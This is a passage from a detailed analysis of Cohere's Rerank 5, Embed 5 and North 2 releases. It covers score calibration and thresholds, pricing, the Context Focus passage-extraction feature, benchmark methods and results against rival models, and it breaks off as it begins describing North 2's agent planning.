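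With calibrated scores, the system can check whether the best passage is good enough. If the top score for the gym question is 0.21 and the threshold is 0.5, the system discards every passage and can tell the employee that it found no relevant document. An agent could first search again with different words. For the question about unused vacation, the top scores might be 0.93, 0.71, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.09. The system would keep two passages instead of five, so the language model would receive 1,000 tokens instead of 2,500.

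The suggested threshold of 0.5 for Pro treats including an irrelevant passage as being as harmful as including a relevant one is helpful. Let g be the benefit of including a relevant passage and c the harm of including an irrelevant one. A passage with probability p of being relevant is worth including when p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c / (c + g). This threshold is 0.5 when g and c are equal, and falls to 0.2 if a lawyer considers a missed passage four times as bad as a useless one. A company can make this calculation only if the scores are calibrated, which is the best practical argument for calibration.

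By the same reasoning, two perfectly calibrated models would need the same threshold if errors had the same consequences. Cohere suggests 0.45 for Fast, so either Fast's scores are slightly too low or Cohere chose the thresholds in some other way. The difference is small, but a company that switches between the models should change the threshold too.

Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping passages that score above a threshold works better than keeping a fixed number. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system returns most of the relevant passages and few irrelevant ones. With Jev's corrected scores, always keeping the top 10 passages gave an F1 of 0.506, while using a threshold gave 0.630. The best threshold on their tuning data was 0.30, well below Cohere's suggestion. However, Jev is a different model, and F1 is only one way to weigh missing relevant passages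 against returning irrelevant ones.

A threshold can also make a system wrongly report that it found nothing. If the five best passages all score 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 excludes them all. But if the scores are accurate probabilities of relevance, and independent of one another, the chance that at least one passage is relevant is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The passages probably resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower, but it can't be below 40% if the scores are accurate. Where a wrong "I don't know" would be harmful, it would be better to show the employee these borderline passages than to hide them.

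### Does one threshold work for every question?

Cohere's launch materials say that scores are consistent across questions and subjects, so one threshold is enough. However, its best-practice page, which names Rerank 5, describes the score as "query dependent" and says it can vary with the question and the passages.

The same page recommends that customers find their own threshold by collecting 30 to 50 typical questions, pairing each with a document that is only just relevant, scoring the pairs with the model and using the average as a guide. If the bank's 40 borderline documents averaged 0.38, it would start with a threshold near 0.38 instead of 0.5.

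Cohere already had this advice on the page in January 2026, nine months before it released Rerank 5. The current page also has a warning about interpreting scores, and its examples, 0.9109375 and 0.04421997, come from sample results on the January version. Cohere probably added the new models' limits without updating the old text. Until it revises the page, customers have two conflicting recommendations from the company.

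Both could be partly right, because a model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about some kinds of question. Suppose 100 passages score 0.8, half of them for personnel questions and half for legal ones. If 48 of the personnel passages and 32 of the legal passages are relevant, the total is 80 and the calibration looks perfect, even though 96% of the personnel passages are relevant and only 64% of the legal ones. ECE wouldn't reveal this unless someone calculated it separately for each group.

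Microsoft (2026), which offers Rerank 5 on its Foundry platform, describes the scores as "stable across runs". Stable scores are useful because a passage should not pass the threshold on one run and fail it on another, but they can still be consistently too high.

Cohere's suggested thresholds are a reasonable starting point, and following the older advice is an easy way to check them, but thirty to fifty documents are too few to confirm the calibration itself. If 30 passages score 0.8 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the share that is relevant could easily be anywhere from 65% to 95%. With 400 passages, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. A company with several kinds of users or documents would need that many passages for each kind.

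### Prices and availability

At the reported prices, a thousand searches cost about $2.50 with Pro and $1.00 with Fast if each search involves 100 documents of 500 tokens. That is 50,000 tokens per search and 50 million in total. The model also has to process the question again with each document, so 20-token questions would raise the totals to $2.60 and $1.04.

CloudPrice's *Rerank Nimble English* lists Rerank 4 Pro at $2.50 and Rerank 4 Fast at $2.00. The column heading suggests these prices are per million tokens, but they are almost certainly per thousand searches, since Pinecone listed the older Rerank 3.5 at $2.00 per thousand requests. If so, Pro costs the same as before for searches of this size and Fast costs half as much.

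The new pricing makes small searches cheaper and large ones more expensive:

| Each search | 1,000 searches with Pro | 1,000 searches with Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 documents of 500 tokens | $0.75 | $0.30 |
| 100 documents of 500 tokens | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 100 documents of 4,096 tokens | $20.48 | $8.19 |
| 100 documents of 20,000 tokens | $100.00 | $40.00 |

A company that raises the document limit to include every page could therefore face a much larger bill. How the cost compares with Rerank 4's depends on how much text Cohere counted as one search.

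Competitors have also cut their prices. *Reranking Just Got Cheaper* (2026), a test by the consultancy hev mind with 30 documents per search, found that a thousand searches cost $0.20 with Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 and about $0.27 with Mixedbread's reranker, which had cost $1.42 a month earlier. Mixedbread charges about $0.03 per million tokens, so the thousand searches must have contained about 9 million tokens, which would cost $0.45 with Rerank 5 Pro and $0.18 with Rerank 5 Fast. Fast is therefore competitive on price, but Pro is worth its higher price only if its results are better.

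Customers can use both models through Cohere's own service, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon SageMaker, or on dedicated machines in Model Vault. Customers who want private deployment have to contact Cohere's sales team.

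## Context Focus: returning passages instead of whole documents

An ordinary reranker can put the right document first, but the language model then has to process the whole document. Context Focus, a new option in Rerank 5, also finds the passages in each document that are relevant to the question, so the application can send the language model only those. In Microsoft's example, an employee with a question about expenses may need only a few passages from a long handbook.

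### What the request and the response contain

Context Focus is off by default. A developer turns it on by adding a setting called relevant_spans to an ordinary Rerank request, and the same call then returns both the document scores and the passages. Cohere's example request uses these values:

| Setting | Example value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| mode | enabled | Turns Context Focus on |
| threshold | 0.3 | Drops passages with lower scores |
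| max_spans | 10 | Limits the number of passages per document |

Context Focus returns each passage as a start position, an end position and a relevance score. For instance, a passage might run from character 4,210 to character 5,410 and score 0.87. The application has to extract the text from its own copy of the document, which must be identical to the one it sent. It also has to count characters, not bytes. The letter "é" takes two bytes in UTF-8, so after 40 such letters a program that counts bytes would be off by 40 positions.

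If no passage in a document reaches the threshold, the result for that document omits the list of passages. This could happen even with a relevant document if many parts of it are slightly relevant but none is highly relevant. Sending the whole document is a sensible fallback. Cohere describes the document scores as calibrated but does not, in its model documentation, describe the passage scores that way, so companies should test the 0.3 threshold on their own questions.

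An application can also use the character positions to highlight passages for a person. This is safer than giving a language model only the passages, because a person who doubts a highlighted sentence can read the text around it.

Cohere's developer reference, *Rerank API (v2)*, describes the passages as the parts of a document that "contributed to its rank". This suggests that Rerank 5 finds them in the same process that scores the document. Neither the reference nor the model documentation explains the method, or says whether passages always begin and end at sentence boundaries. Rerank 5 cuts off each document at 4,096 tokens by default, so Context Focus presumably can't find passages beyond that point.

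### An illustration of the savings

Suppose a search returns ten documents of 2,000 tokens each, and Context Focus finds one 300-token passage in each. These sizes are invented, but they show how quickly the difference grows when an agent keeps all its search results:

| Text the agent has collected | Whole documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 search | 20,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| After 6 searches | 120,000 tokens | 18,000 tokens |
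| After 20 searches | 400,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |

Returning passages saves 17,000 tokens per search, or 85%. With whole documents, the seventh search would exceed Command A+'s context window, while all twenty searches fit easily with passages. Actual savings depend on the settings, because max_spans limits the number of passages but not their length. With a low threshold and ten passages allowed per document, Context Focus could return most of the text.

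Reranking 100 candidates of 2,000 tokens each to find these ten documents costs $0.01 per search with Rerank 5 Pro at the reported price. Removing 17,000 tokens makes up for that if the language model costs at least $0.59 per million input tokens. With Rerank 5 Fast, the break-even price is about $0.24. A company that already reranks its results pays for the scoring anyway, so it keeps the whole saving, provided Context Focus costs nothing extra.

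But the language model no longer receives 1,700 tokens of each document. If the first page of the bank's leave policy limits the policy to permanent staff, and the passage about unused vacation doesn't repeat this, the model may tell a contractor that they can carry over five days.

### What Cohere's agent test shows

In Cohere's launch figures, as reported by DoNews, a search agent using the complete system used up to 41% fewer tokens than one using plain BM25 keyword search, and the share of correct answers rose from 39% to 52%. The article doesn't name the dataset or the agent's language model, or give separate results for each configuration.

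If both figures come from the same configuration, the agent used 59% as many tokens and answered 52% of the questions correctly instead of 39%, which works out to 56% fewer tokens per correct answer. But "up to" suggests that Cohere tested several configurations, and the one that saved the most tokens may not have been the most accurate. Even at 52% accuracy, the agent got almost half of the questions wrong.

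The rise in accuracy probably came from reranking, not Context Focus. In its launch post, Cohere promises that Context Focus lowers token costs but concedes a "minimal loss in answer quality". DoNews also mentions a small loss, without giving a figure. Microsoft, however, writes that sending only the passages can help improve answers. That is possible, since irrelevant text can mislead a model, but Microsoft gives no measurements and advises customers to test the effect themselves.

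Research on other rerankers also suggests that better ranking alone makes agents more accurate. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Reranking consistently improved the agents' accuracy, and moderate reranking often helped more than longer reasoning.

It is harder to tell where the token savings came from, because Context Focus shortens each result but good ranking can also reduce the number of searches. *SOARS* (Lingg, 2026) combined reranking and passage selection in one call, much as Rerank 5 does, but with a different kind of model. On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy from 73.9% to 84.7% and cut its searches from 23 to 14. Even if each search had returned as much text as before, the agent would have collected 39% less text in total.

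Cohere's 41% is also well below the 85% in the illustration. This isn't surprising, because an agent's token count normally includes its instructions and reasoning, and Context Focus doesn't shorten either. If search results made up half of the tokens, cutting them by 85% would reduce the total by about 42%.

A company could separate the two effects by running the same agent with BM25 alone, then with BM25 and Rerank 5, and then with Context Focus added. Comparing the last two runs would show how much Context Focus saves and how many correct answers are lost by using it.

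### Splitting documents before indexing

Companies that split their documents before indexing, like the bank in the earlier example, already avoid sending whole documents. Splitting works with any reranker and also helps first-stage retrieval, whereas Context Focus can only work on documents that the search has already found.

The drawback is that the software chooses the boundaries before anyone asks a question. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a search for the birth date of Wiatt Craig, who studied at Maranatha Baptist University. Several passages give the birth date of someone who studied there, but the right one refers to Craig only as "he". His name is in another passage, so a reranker that scores each passage separately can't tell which date is his.

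Context Focus could do better here because Rerank 5 processes the document before any text is removed. It might recognise that "he" is Craig and return the right sentence. But the language model would still receive a sentence with "he" in place of Craig's name. An application can reduce this problem by putting the document's title before each passage.

The two methods also work together. If the bank sends five passages of 500 tokens to its language model and Context Focus shortens each to 150, the total falls from 2,500 tokens to 750. This 70% reduction removes only 1,750 tokens, so companies that send short passages have less to gain from Context Focus than companies that send whole documents.

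### Trained context pruning

Chirkova, Formal and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe combined reranking and passage selection in one model before Cohere did, and they released the model. Their paper, *Provence* (2025), calls the removal of irrelevant text "context pruning" and explains the method in detail, which Cohere's documentation does not.

Provence's training data came from a language model, Llama 3 8B, which had to answer a question using only a passage of one to ten sentences and cite the sentences it used. The cited sentences became the examples of text to keep. Provence learned to predict whether each token in a passage belonged to such a sentence. In use, it keeps a sentence if more than half of the sentence's tokens score above a threshold. For example, it would keep all of a 20-token sentence if 14 tokens passed, and remove all of it if only 8 did.

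Provence also had to remain a good reranker, so the training combined two errors:

total error = error in choosing tokens + 0.05 × (old relevance score − new relevance score)²

The second part penalises the model when its scores differ from those it gave before it learned to prune. With this penalty, the pruning model ranked documents about as well as the original reranker.

Across seven sets of questions, on subjects from medicine to course schedules, Provence removed about 50% to 80% of the text with little or no loss in answer quality. On one set, the answers improved. With about half of the text removed, language models answered 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast when handling one question at a time, and about twice as fast when handling 256 together.

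Chirkova and colleagues also placed answers at random positions in Wikipedia passages. Provence usually kept the right sentences, but it did worse when they were at the very beginning or end of a passage, because its training data contained few such cases. Anyone testing Context Focus could repeat this experiment with longer documents.

Provence works only in English. *XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2026) extended it to more than 100 languages. On two sets of questions, the new model removed 40% to 60% of the text without reducing answer quality. It could safely remove less on two others, about medicine and online shopping, where the supplied text already closely matched the question. XProvence did better on three of the four sets than DSLR, an older method that scores every sentence separately, which suggests that it usually helps to consider a sentence together with its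 neighbours.

These results make Cohere's claim of a small loss believable, but they don't show how well Context Focus itself works. Provence and XProvence also process one passage at a time, so neither can detect when a sentence matters because of something in another document.

### When the answer depends on several passages

Context Focus works best for targeted questions, according to Cohere's model documentation. A summary needs the whole document. Cohere also warns that tables, forms and code are harder to divide than prose. A table row such as "Montréal, 5, 10" is useless without the column headings.

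A targeted question can still need more than one passage. Suppose the bank's leave policy contains these three, with invented scores for the question about carrying over unused vacation:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| "Eligible employees may carry over five days." | 0.90 |
| "An eligible employee has at least one year of service." | 0.22 |
| "Employees who transfer between provinces may carry over ten days." | 0.27 |

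With a threshold of 0.3, only the first passage reaches the language model, which then answers "five days". An agent might notice the term "eligible employees" and search for its definition. It is much less likely to look for the exception, because the first passage gives no sign that there is one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would include all three passages, but probably also a lot of irrelevant text.

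Sometimes the missing information is in another document. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about when Hull City won the 2016 Championship play-off final in English football. According to one document, the club reached the final. Another gives the date of "this match" as 28 May but doesn't name the club, so a reranker given only that sentence has little basis for connecting it with Hull City. Common tests rarely reveal this problem because most are designed as if a single passage contained the whole answer.

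Their solution is a reranker that compares the embeddings of all candidate passages at once. It also uses each passage's source document and position in that document, so it can connect "this match" with an earlier sentence about the final. Two of its three developers work at RBC Borealis, the research institute of RBC, a Cohere customer.

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, trained a small model to score how useful a passage is in combination with others. They took their training examples from the order in which a reasoning model used passages to reach an answer. Their scores led to better answers than ordinary relevance scores did. *RCER* (2026) describes an approach that takes more computation, in which a language model first writes an analysis of how the candidate passages fit together, then selects which to keep. The answering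 model receives the analysis along with the selected passages, so it doesn't have to work out the connections again.

Agents add another difficulty because they break a task into smaller searches. *ACARE* (Liu, 2026) points out that a document can match one of these searches without helping to answer the user's original question. Its reranker therefore also uses the original question and the agent's reasoning, which improved its results and reduced the number of searches. With Rerank 5, a developer could try including both the original question and the agent's search in the query.

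Overall accuracy can hide these failures. Suppose 90 of 100 test questions need one passage and 10 need several. If Context Focus leaves accuracy on the first group at 80% but lowers it on the second from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy falls only from 78% to 75%. A company whose employees often ask about exceptions should measure accuracy on those questions separately.

It can also send more text around each passage. Adding 200 tokens on each side of the ten passages in the illustration would bring the total to 7,000 tokens, 65% less than the whole documents. That would include a definition in the next paragraph but not one on the first page, so an agent should also be able to open the full document.

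## How well the search models perform in tests

Most claims about search quality rest on a score called nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Testers need a set of questions, a collection of documents, and labels that mark which documents are relevant to each question. A system earns credit for each relevant document in its first ten results, with more credit near the top:

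nDCG@10 = (sum of 1 / log₂(rank + 1) over the relevant documents in the first ten) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

A relevant document scores 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. If the labels have several grades, a highly relevant document scores higher than a slightly relevant one at the same rank.

Suppose a question has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and third. Its raw score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ranking them first and second would give the highest possible raw score, 1.63, so the system's final score is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92.

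Now suppose a newer system finds a third relevant document that nobody has labelled. It puts this document first, which pushes the other two down to ranks 2 and 4. They earn 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, and the score falls to 0.65 although the results are no worse. In fact, they may be better. If the older system missed the third document altogether, adding the missing label reverses the result:

| | Score with two labels | Score with all three labels |
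|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Newer system | 0.65 | 0.97 |

### The main benchmarks

Cohere used several public benchmarks, which are test collections that anyone can use. BEIR covers many kinds of search, such as fact-checking, biomedical questions and finding duplicate questions. According to NVIDIA, MTEB contains most of BEIR and adds tasks such as classification. Judging by its name, nanoMTEB is a much smaller version of MTEB that takes less computing power to run.

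ViDoRe V3 tests search in specialised English and French documents from fields such as finance, energy and pharmaceuticals. Testers can give a model either images of the pages or text extracted from them. The benchmark is hard. In January 2026, the top model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, scored 63.54 out of 100.

BRIGHT consists of 12 datasets in which it takes some reasoning to see how a document relates to a question. For example, *BRIGHT* pairs questions from the Stack Exchange forums with web pages linked in the answers. Such a page may explain the principle behind an answer but share few words with the question. The best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was only about 0.46 at the end of August 2025, according to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025).

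### Embed 5 against its rivals

Cohere claims that Embed 5 Pro had the highest average score of any model it tested and did particularly well on financial data, parsed PDFs and visually rich documents. An outside test supports the general claim but not the one about finance.

Sarı, in *Embedding Models*, compared 25 models for the technology research site AIMultiple. The test had 200 questions, 50 from each of four fields, and 341,040 short passages of text. These were the results for five of the leading models:

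| nDCG@10 | Finance | Contracts | Technical support | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 4 Large | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Embed 5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Embed 5 Fast | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Voyage 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Sarı lists only the top six models for each field, so the table's scores for Fast in medicine and Voyage 4 in finance are calculated from the averages.

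Before rounding, Voyage 4 Large led Embed 5 Pro by 0.851 to 0.850. Its average score was not statistically significantly different from those of the other four models, so a different set of questions could easily have changed the order. Both Embed 5 models scored significantly higher than Embed 4, which got 0.772. This is the best evidence that Embed 5 is an improvement, because Cohere didn't choose the questions or the measure.

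In finance, Pro came fifth, 0.047 behind Voyage 4 Large. With 50 questions, that gap could come from about six on which Voyage put the right passage first and Pro put it second. That is too few to show that Pro is worse at finance, but the result doesn't support Cohere's claim that Pro is especially good at it. Pro came sixth in medicine, where the top six models all scored above 0.95. The Cohere models did best on contracts, where Fast came first and Pro second.

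Pro's average was only 0.010 higher than Fast's, and that difference wasn't significant either. Cohere advises companies to index with Pro and search with Fast. Sarı didn't test that combination, but if it performs somewhere between the two models, companies would lose little quality by using Fast for the questions, at least on texts like these.

Embedding all the test's passages and questions cost $3.74 with Voyage 4 Large, $3.40 with Pro, $2.52 with Fast and $1.87 with Voyage 4. Voyage 4's average was only 0.01 below Fast's, so a company with a lot of text has reason to include it in any comparison.

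For this test, Sarı kept only questions for which BM25 failed to put the right passage in its first ten results. The test is therefore good for checking whether a model can match a question to a passage that is worded differently, but it leaves out questions that keyword search handles easily, such as the many real ones that contain a product name or form number. Language models wrote the questions, and a person checked 40 of the 200.

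Missing labels are also a problem. Of the distinct question-passage pairs that the 25 models returned in their first ten results, 87% had no label and earned no credit. Much of this is expected, because most questions had only one labelled passage, so even a perfect system would have filled the other nine places with unlabelled ones. But a model lost points unfairly whenever it ranked an equally good unlabelled passage above the labelled one.

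### Parsed PDFs and visual documents

Sarı tested only text, so Cohere's claims about PDFs and images need other evidence. Mixedbread, a competitor, ran several models on ViDoRe V3 in September 2026, using text extracted from the pages. Embed 4, Cohere's previous model, averaged 56.7 across the eight collections, ahead of Qwen3 Embedding 8B at 54.2, Gemini Embedding 2 at 52.5 and BM25 at 50.0. This makes it plausible that Embed 5 also beats them.

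Cohere was further behind on page images. In a March 2026 test by Mixedbread, Embed 4 averaged 56.9, behind Voyage Multimodal 3.5 at 57.7 and Qwen3-VL Embedding 8B at 61.1. Mixedbread's own system came first with 64.2. Embed 5 would have to score more than four points higher than Embed 4 to overtake the Qwen model. That gain is plausible, since Pro gained almost eight points on Sarı's text questions, but whether Cohere's tests show that Embed 5 is the best model for page images depends on which rivals they included.

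Competitors have since released more models. Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that NVIDIA's new open models had the best results on ViDoRe V3 at the end of November among models that produce one embedding per page. Embed 5 also produces one embedding per page, so this result directly challenges Cohere's claim if the leaderboard includes Embed 5. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) present Google's small open model, which also accepts images, as suited to uses where privacy comes first. Cohere is targeting that market too, and customers can run an open model on their own machines without negotiating a private deployment.

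Vendors' own results are hard to combine because vendors often use different versions of a benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* reports ViDoRe V2 scores of 64.9 for Google's model and 65.5 for Voyage Multimodal 3.5. On V3, however, Mixedbread found Voyage's model more than five points ahead. Anyone who compared Google's 64.9 on V2 with the 63.54 that led V3 in January would wrongly conclude that Google had the better model.

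### RCP-nDCG@10, Cohere's own measure

On the day it launched Embed 5, Cohere introduced a measure meant to solve the problem of missing labels. Cohere's *RCP-nDCG@10* describes a calibrated AI judge that grades every document a system returns, using the same criteria for every question. RCP stands for Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, the labelling method by Schmidt and colleagues described in the section on calibration. The new measure keeps the formula's extra weight for good results near the top but replaces the fixed labels with the judge's grades. In the example with three relevant documents, the judge would recognise the unlabelled one as relevant, and the newer system would get the correct score of 0.97.

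There is a good case for using an AI judge. Testers often choose which documents to label by looking at what older systems found, as Sarı did with BM25's first 20 results. The better a new model is at finding documents the older systems missed, the more often it returns documents without labels. Paying people to grade every new result would be slow and expensive, while an AI judge can grade the results of each new model. Using the same criteria for every question also makes an average across questions more meaningful.

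However, Cohere writes that it optimised its new search models against this measure. The judge may usually agree with people but still have particular weaknesses. Suppose it agrees with people on 95 of 100 passages but overrates the other five because they repeat the question's wording. A model trained to raise the judge's scores will learn to return more such passages. If they come to make up 20 of every 100 results, the judge and people will agree on only about 80, even though the model's score has gone up. Comparing the judge with people before training wouldn't reveal this, because such passages would still be rare.

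Competitors didn't train their models for Cohere's judge, so the measure could favour Cohere even if everyone acted in good faith. Both Embed 5 models also improved a lot on Sarı's ordinary nDCG@10, so their gains can't come only from being tuned to Cohere's judge. Cohere could address the same concern for Rerank 5 by publishing ordinary scores beside its own, or by asking people to grade the results on which its model and a rival disagree most.

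### Rerank 5's results

According to Cohere's launch figures, as reported by DoNews, Rerank 5 Pro ranked first on 39 of 46 datasets and in the top two on 43. The datasets came from BRIGHT, BEIR, nanoMTEB, ViDoRe V3 and other benchmarks. Pro did especially well on financial reports and scientific literature, and generally beat its main competitors in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Japanese.

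The number of first places is a poor measure of the size of the lead, since a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by ten. It also depends on the choice of datasets. BRIGHT has 12 datasets and ViDoRe V3 has eight, so these two benchmarks could account for 20 of the 46 if Cohere counted each dataset separately.

Pro's most striking result is 82.2 on BRIGHT, 12.4 points above Rerank 4 Pro. According to Future AGI's *Best Rerankers for RAG in 2026*, a buyer's guide from a company that sells AI testing software, this is an RCP-nDCG@10 score. The public leaderboard uses ordinary nDCG@10, so the 82.2 can't be compared with the leaderboard's top score in August 2025, which was 0.46, or 46 out of 100. Rerank 4 Pro's score on Cohere's measure, which must be 69.8 given the 12.4-point gap, is also far above that.

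The comparison with Rerank 4 Pro is more useful because Cohere presumably ran both models on the same test. Rerank 5 Pro closed 41% of the gap between Rerank 4 Pro's score and a perfect score, a large gain for one generation. Some of that gain could come from training against the judge, if Cohere began doing so only after Rerank 4.

Fast may interest many customers more. Its overall search quality was higher than that of competitors' light models and of Rerank 4 Pro, the best model of the previous generation, according to the same launch figures. If that holds on a company's own documents, the company can replace Rerank 4 Pro with a much cheaper model without losing search quality.

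Rerank 5 accepts only text, so Cohere must have run ViDoRe V3 with text extracted from the pages, and the result depends partly on how well the extraction worked. This may not be much of a handicap, since Embed 4 and Gemini Embedding 2 both did almost exactly as well with extracted text as with page images in Mixedbread's two tests. A company whose answers are mostly in charts should still test how well extracted text works first. NVIDIA's new reranker accepts images directly, and Oldridge reports that it had the best results on ViDoRe V3.1, a newer version of the benchmark, at the end of November.

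### Where the candidates come from

A reranker's score depends partly on which first-stage method picked its candidates. On BRIGHT the choice makes an enormous difference. Castorini, a research group at the University of Waterloo, publishes results for several retrieval methods on the benchmark's biology questions:

| First-stage method | nDCG@10 before reranking | Relevant documents among the first 100 |
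|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.182 | 42% |
| BGE-large, an older embedding model | 0.124 | 41% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.210 | 56% |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | 0.425 | 80% |
| Reason-Embed | 0.541 | 92% |

Suppose a question has ten relevant documents. If BM25 finds four of them, even a perfect reranker can only put those four at the top, so its ordinary nDCG@10 can't exceed 0.56. If Reason-Embed finds nine, the limit rises to 0.94. A mediocre reranker given Reason-Embed's candidates could therefore score higher than an excellent one given BM25's.

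DoNews reported the launch figures without naming the first-stage retriever or saying whether the relevant documents were always among the candidates. Reaching 82.2 would be hard with BM25's candidates if missing relevant documents lowered the score. Cohere may have used a strong retriever or added the relevant documents to the candidates. Alternatively, RCP-nDCG@10 may compare a system's order only with the best order of the documents the judge has graded, in which case a document that no system retrieved wouldn't affect the score.

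A comparison between rerankers is fair as long as every model gets the same candidates, but customers can't judge from the score how good the whole search will be. Results are clearer when testers use several retrievers and name them. MongoDB did this for Voyage AI's earlier reranker, rerank-2.5. It took up to 100 candidates per question from BM25 and then from each of three embedding models, so readers can see whether the reranker helps with weak candidates, strong ones or both.

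Sending the reranker more candidates raises the limit on how well it can perform, but also gives it more chances to make a mistake. If a model wrongly scores one irrelevant document in a thousand above the right one, the error will rarely matter among 100 candidates. Among 10,000, the most that Rerank 5 accepts in one request, about ten irrelevant documents would push the right one out of the first ten results. According to Future AGI, Cohere recommends at most 1,000 documents per request.

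### Other rerankers and independent tests

Voyage AI released rerank-3 on 30 September 2026, three weeks before Rerank 5 and at the same price as Pro. Voyage reports that rerank-3 beats Rerank 4 Pro by 2.72% across 95 datasets. This doesn't show whether rerank-3 is better or worse than Rerank 5, because Cohere's larger figure of 12.4 points comes from one difficult benchmark and Cohere's own measure, while Voyage's is an average over many datasets on which Rerank 4 Pro may have left little room for improvement.

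Jina's Reranker v3.5 came out in August. It has about as many parameters as Rerank 5 Fast, but it processes all the candidates together instead of scoring each document separately. This lets it compare documents with one another, which Rerank 5 can't do. Alibaba's Qwen3 rerankers come in three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, under an open licence.

Independent testers have so far mostly covered other models or older ones. Sarı's *Reranker Benchmark*, updated on 16 November, compared eight rerankers on about 145,000 Amazon reviews, but none came from Cohere. The best two, a 1-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and GTE-ModernBERT, raised the share of questions for which the right review came first by 20 percentage points over the same search without a reranker. Jina's older v3 added 19 points and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 15, while Mixedbread's smallest model added only two. A good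 reranker can improve search results a lot, but a larger one isn't necessarily better.

The company Agentset rates rerankers by having a language model choose the better of two rerankers' results and turning its choices into ratings like those of chess players. In February 2026, ZeroEntropy's zerank-2 led the leaderboard with 1,638 points, followed by Rerank 4 Pro with 1,629. Under the usual chess formula, a nine-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons, so the two were practically equal. Future AGI notes that Agentset hasn't updated the leaderboard since.

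Pro doesn't always beat Fast. On Vectorize's *Reranker Leaderboard*, Rerank 4 Fast had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.747 and Rerank 4 Pro 0.678, compared with 0.183 without any reranker. This is an average across questions, where each question scores 1 point if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. A company choosing between the two versions of Rerank 5 should therefore try the cheaper one first.

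### What an average can hide

In most test questions, the right document shares some important words with the question. A model can do well on these by favouring similar wording, and then fail when the wording is misleading. For example, an employee might ask, "Can contractors carry over unused vacation?" The bank has these two passages:

- "Employees can carry over unused vacation until 31 March."
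- "Temporary staff lose any untaken leave when their assignment ends."

The passage about employees repeats most of the question, but the passage about temporary staff answers it. Castorini's biology results show how badly search can do when the wording doesn't point to the right passage. BGE-large, which is meant to match meanings, did even worse than keyword search.

An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 90 of 100 test questions share their wording with the right document and 10 have misleading wording:

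| | Shared wording | Misleading wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.880 |

Model A would rank first on a leaderboard, but a bank should probably prefer Model B, because employees can often find the easy answers themselves and a wrong rule about contractors could cause someone to lose their vacation.

Rerank 5's large improvement on BRIGHT suggests that it relies less on shared wording than Rerank 4 did, since the benchmark was designed around questions where matching words is not enough. But BRIGHT covers subjects such as biology and mathematics, and a company's exceptions and definitions are difficult in a different way. A company can test these directly by taking a passage that answers a real question, writing a copy with one condition wrong, such as "permanent employees" instead of "contractors", and adding as many of the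 question's words as possible to the copy. A model that handles the condition correctly should still score the original higher. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so a result near 50% would be a clear warning.

Testing with more questions also makes the scores more precise. Future AGI recommends collecting 100 to 500 real questions. In Sarı's embedding test, which used 200, Voyage 4 Large's score had an uncertainty of about 0.03 in either direction. The uncertainty would be almost 0.05 with 100 questions and below 0.02 with 800. Comparing two models question by question on the same set gives a more precise answer, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

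## North 2: how employees build and run agents

North is Cohere's product for completing whole office tasks, in which finding the right passage is usually only one step. For example, someone who reports on suppliers every week needs the contracts, the delivery records, the company's rule for what counts as late, a manager's approval and a finished document.

### What changed from the first North

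The first North already covered much of this. According to Cohere's *Introducing North* (2025), employees could build agents without technical skills, combine several of them in one workflow and automate "weekly roundups". The main additions in North 2 are a redesigned agent harness and several ways to give agents lasting knowledge:

| | Before North 2 | Added in North 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tasks | Agents and multi-step automations | Redesigned harness for longer tasks |
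| Company knowledge | Search and connected data | Memory between sessions, shared libraries, skills |
| Results | Documents, tables and graphs | Slide decks, dashboards and small apps |
| Automations | Planning, scheduling, testing and approvals | More controls and reporting across the organisation |

The press presented some older features as new. Riley (2026), in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*, writes that employees can now share agents across a company, but BetaKit reported in January 2025 that Cohere was already promising easy sharing. Paul Teyssier, Cohere's vice-president for AI products, told Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget*, that the change to automations had less to do with making a process repeatable than with controlling and reporting on many automations at once.

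### From a request to a plan

Suppose an employee in a bank's purchasing department types, "Every Monday, list last week's late deliveries, check the contracts for penalties and draft a report for the head of purchasing." In this request, "late" could mean after the date on the order or after any grace period in the contract. If a delivery due on Tuesday arrives on Thursday and the contract allows three days' grace, the delivery has missed the order date but the supplier owes no penalty.

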